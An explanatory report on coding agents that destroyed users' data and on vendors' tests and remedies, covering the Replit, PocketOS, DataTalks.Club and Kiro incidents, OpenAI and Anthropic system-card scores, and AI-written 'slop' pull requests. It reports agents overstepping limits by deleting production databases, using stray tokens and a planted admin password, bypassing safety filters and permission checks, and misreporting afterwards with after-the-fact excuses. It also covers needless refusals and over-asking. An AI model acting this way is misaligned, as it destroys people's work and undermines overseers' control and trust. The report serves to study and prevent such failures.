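When a user asks an agent why it did something, the model generates a reply from whatever part of the conversation is still in its prompt, rather than looking up a stored reason. It can usually read back the command it ran, but it has at best limited access to the process that produced the command, apart from any reasoning it wrote out at the time. Its explanation is therefore mostly an inference from text that a person could also read. Because models learn from human writing, an agent that has deleted a database may say "I panicked" because a person might write that in the same situation.

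The wording of the question also affects the answer. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the Replit agent made its admission "when pushed". Tassos asked whether he had ever given permission to delete everything on his drive, and the agent replied, "No, you absolutely did not". But he had turned on Turbo mode, which let the agent execute commands without asking. If he had asked whether that mode allowed the command, the agent might well have said yes.

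These explanations can also change. The Antigravity agent first wrote that its command appeared to have targeted the wrong folder, and later that "the system" had mishandled the command. Zhong and colleagues list a case in which an agent broke a rule against committing code and made up a justification when the user confronted it. Their counts of how often agents apologise or misreport cover many more cases. News reports can make such accounts look more reliable than they are. How-To Geek's article on Antigravity, which the AI Incident Database reprints, relies on "the logs the AI itself reviewed", so its account still comes from the agent.

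At least two other explanations fit the published facts about Replit as well as panic does. The agent may have taken the empty results to mean that the database was already empty and that rebuilding it would lose nothing. Or, after nine days of work, the harness may have shortened the conversation and dropped the instruction to freeze from the model's prompt. Checking for existing records before any deletion would help with the first problem, and repeating the instruction in every prompt would help with the second. Neither would do much about panic, and it is unclear what panic would mean in a language model.

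Engineers can still use an agent's confession to decide where to look. They could check the Replit agent's mention of empty queries against the database's log. Gemini CLI's guess that `mkdir` had failed was apparently right, and Gupta could confirm that the folder was missing by looking for it.

The best evidence of what an agent did is a log that the harness writes as it works, with the exact text of each command, the folder it ran in and the output. Such logs can have gaps. In October 2025 the developer Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had started deleting files from the top of his system downwards. Docker says the logs contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for files the agent could not delete, but Zhong and colleagues note that they lacked the exact command. A log kept in the home directory can also be deleted with everything else there, so a copy should be stored on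 another machine.

Finding out why a model chose a command requires an experiment. An investigator could restore a copy of the project in a sandbox, give the same model the same conversation up to the deletion, and record what it does over many runs. They could then change one thing at a time. If the agent often deletes the database after empty query results but rarely after normal ones, the empty results probably contributed. If repeating the freeze instruction stops the deletions, the agent may have lost track of it. The vendor is usually best placed to do this because it has the full prompt and the exact model version.

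### Why the freeze did not hold

When most software companies announce a code freeze, they also withdraw permission to merge or release changes. Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in the model's prompt, and SaaStr concluded that enforcing a real one was "simply impossible" on Replit. Masad drew a similar lesson about the database, writing that such a deletion "should never be possible".

Replit responded mainly by changing what the agent could access. It began separating development and production databases, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes this change as in beta soon after the incident. On August 1, Palmer (2025), Replit's head of developer relations, announced that the agent could now read Replit's documentation and that a new database screen made it easier to tell the two databases apart. Replit's *September 5, 2025* (2025)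 release notes list a new mode for planning without changing code, which Masad had promised after the deletion.

According to Replit's current documentation, *Development and production*, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. An agent that ignores an instruction can still wreck the test data but cannot directly delete customers' records.

Publishing a Replit app also applies structural changes from its development database to its production database, so the two are not fully separate. If the agent deletes a column during testing, the next release could delete that column's live data. Replit's publishing screen flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the safeguard at that step depends on the user reading the warning.

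A planning mode has limits too. SaaStr welcomed the idea but doubted that it would enforce a freeze, since the user would still have to leave the mode to get any work done. Zhong and colleagues collected reports that include a complaint that Claude Code's plan mode relied only on instructions to the model, so the agent could still edit files and run shell commands. They conclude that instructions in ordinary language cannot reliably prevent a model's mistakes.

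Tassos accepted some of the blame for using Turbo mode, but argued that a company whose tool can issue an irreversible command shares the responsibility. Docker proposed running the agent in a sandbox where the tilde refers to the project's folder instead of the user's home directory. The command from December would still delete the project there, but not the user's other files. Docker also lets users mark a folder as read-only, so that the operating system rejects any attempt to delete its contents, regardless of the model's instructions or output.

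## From November 2025: training models not to destroy users' work

A read-only folder cannot protect the files an agent is supposed to edit. By default, OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox that limits its edits to the current project, but that project often contains the user's unsaved or uncommitted work. Whether that work survives depends largely on how the model treats it.

On November 18, 2025, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, the safety report for a new coding model. In it, OpenAI reported that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task.

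For example, an agent might be renaming a function across twenty files while the user rewrites a few lines in one of them. When the agent next looks at that file, it finds changes it did not make. It can work around them, or it can restore the file to its last committed version and start again, which destroys the user's edits.

OpenAI did not explain the pattern. One possibility is that nobody else edits the files in most practice tasks, so an unexpected change usually means something has gone wrong, and returning to a known state is a sensible way to finish.

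OpenAI also warned that simple instructions such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead to dangerous commands. `git reset --hard` returns the project's tracked files to a saved commit and discards later edits. `git clean -xfd` deletes a folder's untracked files, including ones the project deliberately keeps out of Git, such as local settings. `git push --force` replaces the history on a shared server with the agent's version, which can remove colleagues' commits.

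### Practising with a simulated user

To change this behaviour, OpenAI added a "user model" to the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The training worked roughly as follows.

1. The agent starts a practice coding task.
2. While it works, the user model makes edits that conflict with what the agent is doing.
3. The agent encounters these edits and has to decide how to continue.
4. If the agent has not reverted the user's changes by the end of the attempt, it receives a positive reward.

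This avoids the main difficulty with the side-effect penalties of 2018 to 2020, which required a measure of how much the agent had changed its whole environment. The training program can record exactly which edits came from the simulated user and check whether they are still there. The agent can also make its mistakes on a disposable copy.

However, the reward covers only one kind of damage. It doesn't directly train models to be careful with live databases or home directories, and OpenAI did not report whether the caution carried over to them. An agent could also comply with the rule by never undoing anything, including its own mistakes.

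### OpenAI's scores from GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.5

OpenAI built a new test to check whether the training had worked. It measures how well a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions, with higher scores being better. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0.75, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex and 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex.

This is fairly weak evidence that the simulated user helped. GPT-5.1-Codex had already scored 0.04 higher than its predecessor, and Codex-Max was built on an updated base model, so some or all of its further gain of 0.05 could have come from other improvements. A better experiment would compare two copies of the same model, one trained with the simulated user and one without. The test also closely resembles the training, so a higher score is only weak evidence that the model avoids other kinds of destruction.

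OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, gives scores for four later models and adds two measures from a harder test.

| Model | Destructive action avoidance | User work preserved (harder test) | Perfect reversion (harder test) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
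| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

If the avoidance score is the share of test cases that a model handled safely, failures fell from about one in three to one in ten. Small differences, such as the drop from 0.88 to 0.86, may mean nothing. OpenAI notes that its figures for older models come from their latest versions and can vary slightly from those it published at launch. (The table stops before GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in 2026.)

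In the harder test, the agent has to clean up after a long session by undoing its own changes and leaving the user's in place. Both may be in the same file, and Git does not record who typed an uncommitted line, so the agent has to use the session history to work out which changes are its own. Because the session is long, the harness may have replaced part of that history with a summary.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on the main test but only 0.08 for preserving the user's work on the harder one. A model can apparently learn to leave a user's edits alone when it runs into them but still destroy them when someone asks it to undo changes.

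GPT-5.4 Thinking did much better at preserving the user's work, but scored only 0.18 for perfect reversion. This suggests that it often spared the user's changes by also leaving some of its own behind, which is the loophole in the original reward. OpenAI says it trained its agents to revert their own changes after long sessions while protecting a simulated user's work. GPT-5.5 scored 0.52 for perfect reversion, but its score for preserving the user's work barely rose, from 0.53 to 0.57. It is still safer for users to commit their own edits before asking it to undo a long session.

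### Restarting sessions just before the damage

Anthropic built one of its tests from actions its models had taken. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic says its main new concern is reckless actions that the model takes to achieve a user's goal but that the user would not endorse.

The researchers collected transcripts of Anthropic's own Claude Code sessions in which Mythos Preview or the older Claude Opus 4.6 had taken destructive actions without explicit permission, such as deleting files, killing running jobs or using forceful Git operations. They cut each transcript off just before the destructive action and had each model take one action from there. Another language model judged whether that action was clearly destructive, borderline or neither.

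Mythos Preview acted destructively less often than Opus 4.6, whichever model's sessions the transcripts came from, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the source. All the rates were below 50%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that destructive behaviour is abnormal even in these situations.

That reading is a bit generous. The researchers chose these moments because a model had done something destructive, and some of those actions were probably due to chance, so the same model would tend to do better on a second try even if its training hadn't improved. A rate well below 50% would also still be alarming when someone could lose their work.

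The test covers only the next action, so a model that lists a folder's contents and then deletes the folder anyway would pass. Checking the contents first is usually a good sign, but it doesn't protect the files by itself.

Tests built from past accidents can also make a new model look safer than it is. If an old model carelessly deletes branches and a new one carelessly kills other people's jobs, a test made from the old model's sessions would include many chances to delete branches but few to kill jobs. Anthropic acknowledges this bias and used sessions from both models to allow for it. It says it is looking for ways to cover more situations without relying on resumed sessions.

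### A test that also counts giving up

Another of Anthropic's tests puts the agent halfway through a task that is hard to finish without side effects. Time is short and there is no human to ask. A separate model simulates the output of every command, so the agent cannot damage anything real.

Anthropic counts both destructive action and being "ineffective" as failures. An agent is ineffective if it refuses before establishing that there is a real obstacle, or gives up at the first difficulty without looking for a safe alternative. If only destructive action counted, an agent that did nothing, like the most heavily penalised ones in Turner and colleagues' experiments, would never fail.

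Mythos Preview acted destructively in 0.3% of runs and was ineffective in another 0.5%. Both rates were the lowest among the models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a secondary summary, describes experiments in which researchers strengthened patterns of a model's internal activity associated with particular emotions or personality traits. Patterns linked to feeling peaceful or relaxed led to less deliberation and more destructive actions. Patterns linked to frustration, or to a cautious and perfectionist character, had the opposite effect. These results are consistent with the model doing less damage when it spends longer on the problem before acting.

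### Later Claude models

Anthropic reported that destructive actions and over-refusals, in which the model declines requests that would probably do no harm, both fell substantially from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. A developer can therefore reduce destructive actions without simply making the model refuse more.

The problem remained in June 2026. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Anthropic rated the model's overall behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and slightly behind that of Mythos Preview. The model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analyses of its internal activity indicated that it was "aware that these actions are transgressive" as it took them.

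This is better evidence than a model's admission afterwards, because it comes from the model's activity during the action. If the finding is right, teaching a model which actions are off limits will not be enough, since the model already has that information and acts anyway.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has no separate section on destructive actions, so it gives no figure directly comparable to the earlier 0.3%. Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less often than previously released models, which should help with instructions like Lemkin's code freeze. But it was slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to bypass required human approval, although less willing than Mythos 5.

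Anthropic also monitors how its staff use the models, and it found rare cases in which the model had worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model had launched subagents with their permission checks turned off. These incidents made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and in all of them the model was trying to finish the user's task. Unlike the test scores, this figure comes from real work, but it counts evasions of safeguards, most of which may have destroyed nothing.

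### Asking too often

An agent can also avoid blame by asking permission for everything. If a user lists three log files and tells the agent to delete them, asking the user to confirm the deletion adds nothing. An agent that keeps doing this needs constant supervision, which defeats much of the purpose of using one. Developers have a commercial reason to reduce such interruptions, and OpenAI promotes GPT-5.5 as a model that "asks for less guidance" and keeps going until the work is done.

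OpenAI tests whether the model asks for confirmation during computer use, where the agent operates ordinary programs instead of typing commands. It trains the model to follow a written policy, included in its instructions, on when to ask. OpenAI can change the policy quickly if it finds a problem, and developers using the API can supply their own. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 for confirming financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes communication and 0.94 for other confirmations.

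OpenAI does not state whether a needless question lowers these scores. If 10 of 100 actions require confirmation, one agent might ask about all 100, while another asks about 9 of the 10 that require it and 5 of the other 90. A score that counts only missed confirmations would give the first agent 1.00 and the second 0.90, although the first interrupted the user needlessly 90 times. To measure both missed confirmations and needless questions, a laboratory would have to publish the share of required confirmations that the agent requested and the share of other actions that it interrupted.

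Anthropic's measures don't quite capture this either. Its "ineffective" category covers refusing and giving up, in a scenario where the model has nobody to ask. Its over-refusal measure covers requests the model turns down. An agent that completes the whole job but stops for permission at every step could do well on both.

Another Anthropic test gives the model an impossible task, such as forwarding an email that does not exist. The model should tell the user and ask what to do, rather than write a new email and forward that. Mythos Preview improvised less often than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and instructions discouraging such behaviour worked better on it. Pairing each impossible task with one where the email exists would show whether a model had learned to recognise a real problem or just to ask more often.

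### From test scores to losses

A score of 0.90 does not mean that GPT-5.5 destroys something in one session out of ten. Laboratories choose situations in which destruction is tempting, and most sessions never reach one. A rough estimate of the actual losses would need several more numbers:

permanent losses = sessions × share with a dangerous situation × failure rate × share with no surviving copy

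As a hypothetical example, if a dangerous situation arose in one of every 200 sessions, the model failed in 10% of those situations, and no copy of the work survived in a quarter of the failures, a million sessions would lead to 125 permanent losses. The tests estimate only the failure rate, and only for the situations the laboratory chose. If a new model halved that rate but people used it three times as much, losses would rise by half.

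Something similar seems to have happened with Mythos Preview. Anthropic recorded more incidents of reckless behaviour with it, even though the model did better than its predecessors in tests. The company attributes the increase to the model's wider use and, to a lesser extent, to somewhat worse behaviour in early versions.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic reported significant rates of such awareness in Mythos 5 and found that the model did not always mention it. Tests based on real sessions are presumably harder to recognise, but models may still detect them. When external testers asked Mythos Preview to tell real work from reproductions of the same tasks, it was right 74% to 78% of the time, depending on how they made the reproductions.

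## Early 2026: deleted cloud databases and backups

The damage agents do depends on what their commands can reach, as well as on how often they make mistakes. In February and April 2026, agents deleted the production databases of two small organisations, along with the backups the owners were relying on. Both owners recovered their data only because their hosting companies held copies that the owners could not see.

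### DataTalks.Club and the wrong state file

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering, and runs its course platform on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes how Claude Code wiped the platform on February 26 while working on a different website.

The agent was using Terraform, a tool that builds cloud infrastructure from a written description of the servers, networks and databases the user wants. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the resources it manages and links each to its entry in the description. `terraform plan` lists the changes needed to make the resources match the description, `terraform apply` makes those changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes every resource listed in the state file. Terraform does not search the cloud account for resources missing from the state file, so the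 effect of a command depends on which state file is in the working folder.

| State file | Effect of `terraform apply` | Effect of `terraform destroy` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Builds a second copy of everything | Deletes nothing |
| Record of a half-built second copy | Finishes the second copy | Deletes the second copy |
| Record of production | Updates production to match the description | Deletes production |

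Grigorev wanted to move the website of another project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. Claude advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, but he put both in one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also just changed computers and left the Terraform state file on the old one.

1. At about 10 p.m. the agent ran `plan` and `apply` without a state file, and Terraform began building a second copy of the existing platform.
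2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, asked why Terraform was creating them, and cancelled the command. Some of the duplicates already existed.
3. He told the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's own command-line tool and delete only those.
4. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
5. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev did not notice.
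6. The agent wrote that it could not finish the clean-up with the AWS tool and that `terraform destroy` would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev let it continue.

Terraform now had an accurate record of production, so it deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the live platform. With the state file from step 2, the same command would have removed only the duplicates. Terraform normally lists what it will delete and waits for the user to type "yes", but Grigorev's timeline mentions an auto-approve command, which skips that step.

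AWS had been taking a snapshot of the database every night. The event log showed that AWS had made the latest one, but Grigorev could not open it. Amazon's database service deletes automated snapshots along with the database unless the deletion request includes an option to keep them. Support staff confirmed that the snapshots were gone.

Grigorev upgraded to a faster support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. The support team then found a snapshot that did not appear in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. The platform held two and a half years of students' work, and Grigorev writes that the loss would otherwise have been permanent for the older courses.

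### PocketOS and the domain token

The PocketOS deletion happened on Friday, April 24, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day. According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in staging when a service rejected its login details. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, found the one for managing web domains in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single request to delete the volume.

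The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers and did not indicate whether it belonged to staging or production. Railway did not ask for confirmation. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only". It reconstructed this explanation after the event, as the Replit agent did when it talked of panic, but the explanation is at least consistent with the request.

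Crane gives a lot of weight to the agent's admission that it had broken its safety rules. The agent had been told never to guess. But the specific ban it quoted covered destructive Git commands, and deleting a cloud volume is not a Git command. A careful engineer would apply the same caution to both, but the rule did not explicitly require it.

Crane thought that deleting the volume had deleted the backups stored on it too. But Abdelwahab says the old API route also deleted the volume's dependent records, which made the backups "look unavailable" on the website. By that account, some backups may have survived. Either way, PocketOS could not use them, and the newest backup it could restore was three months old.

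On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Companies that had signed up in the previous three months were still being charged, but their PocketOS accounts no longer existed.

The 30 hours given in many news reports seems to be the time between the deletion and Crane's post. By then PocketOS was running again on the old backup, but without its recent data. Railway recovered that data on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, were in contact, so most of the delay came before the repair began. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent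 that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

Cooper told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token had called an old part of the API that did not delay deletions. Leib had asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also not answered Fortune's questions about the DataTalks.Club case.

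### The AWS outage and Kiro

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on an AWS outage in December 2025 involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to Reuters' summary, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper's sources were anonymous Amazon employees, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*. Amazon published a rebuttal.

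| Point | Press account | Company's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and recreate an environment | User error, specifically a misconfigured role |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Extent | A system customers use to manage costs | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Number of outages | Two in December | One, with the claim of a second "entirely false" |

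A role is a set of permissions that AWS gives to a person or program. Amazon says the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with a manual action. This may well be true, but Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment. The outage may have required both an overly broad role and a bad decision by the agent.

Deleting and recreating a cloud resource is an ordinary way to update it when a tool cannot change it in place. This does little harm in staging but interrupts the service in production. The newsletter Last Week in AWS, which mocked Amazon's rebuttal, describes the event as this kind of replacement and says it took down Cost Explorer, the cost-management service, in mainland China.

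An AWS spokesperson also said that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that users configure what it may do, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. There is no public log, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone approved the deletion. The evidence for a limited outage involving excessive permissions is good, but the evidence about Kiro's decisions is weaker. None of these accounts mentions lost data.

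The argument resumed in March, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. Nolan reports that internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said only one of them involved AI, and that AI did not cause it.

### The dispute over responsibility

Grigorev blamed himself for letting the agent run Terraform commands from start to finish and for never fully testing whether he could restore his backups. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and argued that PocketOS had followed vendors' recommendations by using a leading model with explicit safety rules.

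The blog post *AI didn't delete your database, you did* replies that people cannot blame a tool for their own mistakes, and asks why Crane had an API endpoint that could delete his whole database. The question is a little unfair, because the endpoint belonged to Railway. The Daily WTF criticised Railway for issuing such powerful tokens and PocketOS for keeping one in its codebase.

Crane and Railway also disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane wrote that every token was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything. Abdelwahab mentions narrower tokens that are limited in where they work, but Crane also wanted to limit what a token could do. If the web domains belonged to the production service, a token restricted to production could still have deleted the production volume. Of the options Abdelwahab lists, only the login system for third-party apps offers detailed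 permissions.

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) analyses the case as an insurer might, as a layered failure of token access and storage design. This seems right, and it explains why the argument is hard to settle. Any one of several changes would have prevented the loss, so each party can point to something another should have done.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline to test how much an agent's surroundings matter. Each rebuild had a matched control without the hazard that the original report blamed. In the rebuilt Replit case, a project's automated tests used the production database, while in the control the tests used a temporary one. Agents wiped the production data in about half of the sessions where the tests used the production database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

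Across all the rebuilds, agents running on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls. The researchers had checked that even a deliberately reckless agent could not cause the harm in the controls, so the low rate there does not clear the models of blame. The rate with the hazard present is more informative, because it shows that agents usually avoided the mistake, so judgement matters, but made it far too often to rely on judgement alone.

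Wang and colleagues also tried adding a warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence. This cut the harm rate to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and lowered it for the other four models. A note of the same length that did not mention the hazard left the rate between 83% and 98%. Many of these agents seem to have missed the danger. But someone has to know about a hazard to write the warning, and Crane did not know what his token could do.

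A dangerous set-up can also go unnoticed because it has not yet caused harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had turned off approvals for their agents on machines with access to production databases. Two of the agents deleted production tables, but the company did not treat the deletions as incidents because the tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them. On a different task, an agent with the same permissions could have destroyed customers' data.

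### What would have stopped the deletions

The table below gives the likely effect of each remedy in the two database cases if everything else had stayed the same. It omits the Kiro outage because too little detail is public, although by Amazon's account a correctly configured role would have prevented that outage.

| Remedy | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Prevents it, if limited to the new website | Prevents it, if limited to domain changes or already expired |
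| Separate production account | Prevents it | Prevents it, if no production token is within reach |
| Deletion protection | Saves the database, but not the rest of the platform | Prevents it, unless the token can turn the protection off |
| Delayed deletion | Allows a quick recovery | Allows a quick recovery |
| Backups the agent cannot erase | Allow a restore without AWS's help | Allow a restore without Railway's help |
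| Human review of planned changes | Prevents it, if the reviewer reads the list | Prevents it only if Railway enforces the review |

A narrow credential permits only the operations a task needs. A short-lived credential expires after minutes or hours, so an agent that finds an old one in a file cannot use it. Railway now recommends connecting agents through a service that issues short-lived tokens and keeps none on the user's disk. Narrow credentials are harder to use with Terraform, which needs permission to delete the resources it manages.

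Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, measured the effect of restricted credentials. They gave small open-weight models tasks such as tidying up a database, across nine database systems. The restricted accounts generally could not delete whole tables but could still delete individual rows. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, two of the most common systems, this left the loss of original data almost unchanged, partly because the agents deleted rows instead. (Some of those deletions followed instructions that the researchers had planted in the data.)

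The researchers had also left an administrator's password in one of the tables. Agents with restricted accounts used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request. Most agents never came across the password, but one model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password. Restricting an agent's account gives little protection if the agent can find a more powerful credential. The models tested are much weaker than the one at PocketOS, so the rates may not apply to it, but the behaviour is similar.

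Credentials for one AWS account give no access to another unless someone grants it. If Grigorev had put the new website in its own account and given the agent only that account's credentials, AWS would have rejected any request to delete the course platform, whatever the state file contained. He now says he is considering separate accounts for development and production.

A staging system gradually becomes less like production, so a change that works in one may fail in the other. In an interview on Latent Space's *Railway*, Cooper proposed giving agents fresh copies of production with personal data altered. He said that without such copies, an agent working on production would eventually delete the database.

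Deletion protection is a setting that makes a service refuse to delete a resource until someone turns the setting off. Grigorev has enabled it in both Terraform and AWS. He acknowledges that a command can remove it, and an agent trying to finish a clean-up might run that command. The protection is stronger if the agent's credential does not allow it to change the setting. Crane wanted providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as one by text message.

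Delayed deletion hides a resource immediately but keeps its data for a set period. Railway's 48-hour delay would have been long enough for PocketOS, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. Railway now delays deleting backups too. However, delaying volume deletion doesn't protect against an agent that deletes or overwrites records inside the database.

Some database systems have a similar safeguard. Cassandra takes a snapshot before it deletes or empties a table, and Kaya and colleagues recorded no permanent losses in 432 trials on it. On MySQL and SQLite, the rate of permanent loss was 15%. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers cleared the MySQL log that might have helped rebuild the data.

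In more than half of the trials with permanent losses, across all the systems, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of a table. One task was to remove everything the application did not use, and the list of things to keep did not include the backup. An agent doing this kind of cleanup can mistake a backup stored next to the original for something unneeded.

Grigorev now keeps some backups outside Terraform's control, in storage that preserves earlier versions of deleted files. These backups would survive another `terraform destroy`, but an agent with full access to his AWS account could still delete them, so storing them in a separate account would be safer. Every night, a program tests the latest backup by restoring it to a new database and running a query.

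Human review would have been the easiest protection for DataTalks.Club. Grigorev had already caught the first mistake that evening by noticing an implausibly long list of new resources. Before the deletion, however, he read only the agent's explanation, which sounded reasonable. A list of what Terraform was about to delete would have included the production database. He now reads every plan himself and runs any destructive command by hand.

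Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access after the Kiro outage. Railway's website lets users inspect a batch of changes before applying them, but the PocketOS agent did not use the website. A review can stop an agent with a valid token only if the provider holds the request until a person approves it. Approval prompts on the user's own machine are easier to add, but users often turn them off or approve without reading.

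## 2025 and 2026: floods of trivial and unwanted code changes

Pull requests protect a project from destructive changes, but somebody has to review them. In 2025 and 2026, many maintainers of open-source projects, which publish their code and invite outsiders to improve it, complained about "AI slop", the usual name for AI-written pull requests that look plausible but have little value.

Agents also make needless edits in projects where they have write access. They rewrite code that already works, restructure files nobody mentioned, or write a new function that duplicates an existing one. The user's own team then has to maintain the extra code. Researchers have counted slop in public projects, but they have mostly studied needless edits in controlled tests.

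### How much slop maintainers report

For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose searched 10,000 popular, mature projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop, either with a label or by changing the request's title. After removing false matches by hand, they had 1,786 requests from 76 projects.

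The earliest dated from July 2024. There were only a few a month until the autumn of 2025, then 62 in January 2026 and a peak of 342 in May. June and July, the last months in the data, were almost as high. Transformers, a library for running AI models, had 454, and Click, a toolkit for building command-line programs, had 291. Together, these two projects accounted for about 42% of the total. Half of the affected projects had fewer than five.

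Most of the requests were small, with a median of 37 changed lines. Maintainers merged only 11 of them, or about 1%. The merge rate was 84.73% in a study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools. This comparison is of limited use because maintainers mostly apply the label to requests they are turning down, which almost guarantees a low merge rate.

Maintainers gave no reason for rejection in 439 cases. In 141 others they cited a breach of the project's AI policy, in 122 they said the changes made no sense to them, and in 117 they said the pull request simply looked AI-generated. They called 92 pointless and 76 duplicates of other open requests. They objected to only five for fixing typos or making similarly minor changes. Triviality was therefore only part of the problem, since many of the requests were wrong, redundant or against the rules. One removed the project's automated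 checks so that the build would pass.

The search could find only requests that maintainers had marked with particular words, in a label or in the title. The total is a lower bound because it leaves out bad requests that maintainers closed without marking, as well as any that were deleted. Seven disappeared while the researchers were still working on them. However, part of the increase may reflect the spread of the word "slop", and beginners may have written some of the requests without AI. The people who submitted the requests protested in 4.1% of cases, sometimes insisting that they had not used AI.

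Raskin and colleagues suggest that the problem may be less severe across open source than it seems to maintainers of the affected projects, although they think those maintainers have good reason to feel overwhelmed. The concentration of slop in a few projects supports this view. But the count is a lower bound, so the other 9,924 projects may have had some too, and a measure that doesn't depend on labels is useful.

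Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, fitted a statistical model to weekly activity in 294 widely used projects during 2023 and 2024, then compared its projections for 2025 with what happened. The projects received 6.8% more pull requests than expected, or about 520 extra a week, and the share merged was about 1% lower. Among people who contributed to a project only once, the merge rate was 18% lower than expected, or about nine percentage points.

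These changes are modest, though the paper's title compares the problem to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by flooding it with traffic. Only about 25 of the 520 extra requests a week came from one-time contributors. The rest came from repeat contributors, many of whom may have become more productive. The researchers could not observe who used AI, and they acknowledge that other changes in 2025 could have contributed. They also excluded accounts marked as bots, so they missed agents that submit under their own names. Their data end in December 2025, just before the steepest rise in labelled slop.

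### How agents' pull requests fare in general

Most pull requests that agents write are useful enough to be merged. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed requests from agents in projects with at least 500 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and found that maintainers had merged 6,774 (61%). *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 requests that people made with Claude Code, compared with 91.0% of human-written requests. When reviewers asked for revisions, both kinds needed a similar amount of rework.

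Such comparisons depend heavily on where people use agents. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) looked at changes to files like the Terraform descriptions that Grigorev's agent worked from. Maintainers merged 78.9% of human requests and 87.4% of those in which the contributor had used an agent without disclosing it. Within the same project, however, and after adjusting for size and date, they merged undisclosed agent requests 4 percentage points less often than human ones. The overall rate for these requests was higher apparently because people had used agents more in projects that accept most requests anyway. Where the contributor disclosed the agent, the gap within a project was 10.4 points.

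Agents also differ from one another. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that developers later reversed 6.1% of the changes written by OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for human changes. Requests from GitHub's Copilot drew the most human reviews and demands for changes. Across all five agents in the study, the added code was less likely than human code to contain warning signs of a security problem, such as a password written into the program. The data ends in July 2025, so it covers much older models than today's.

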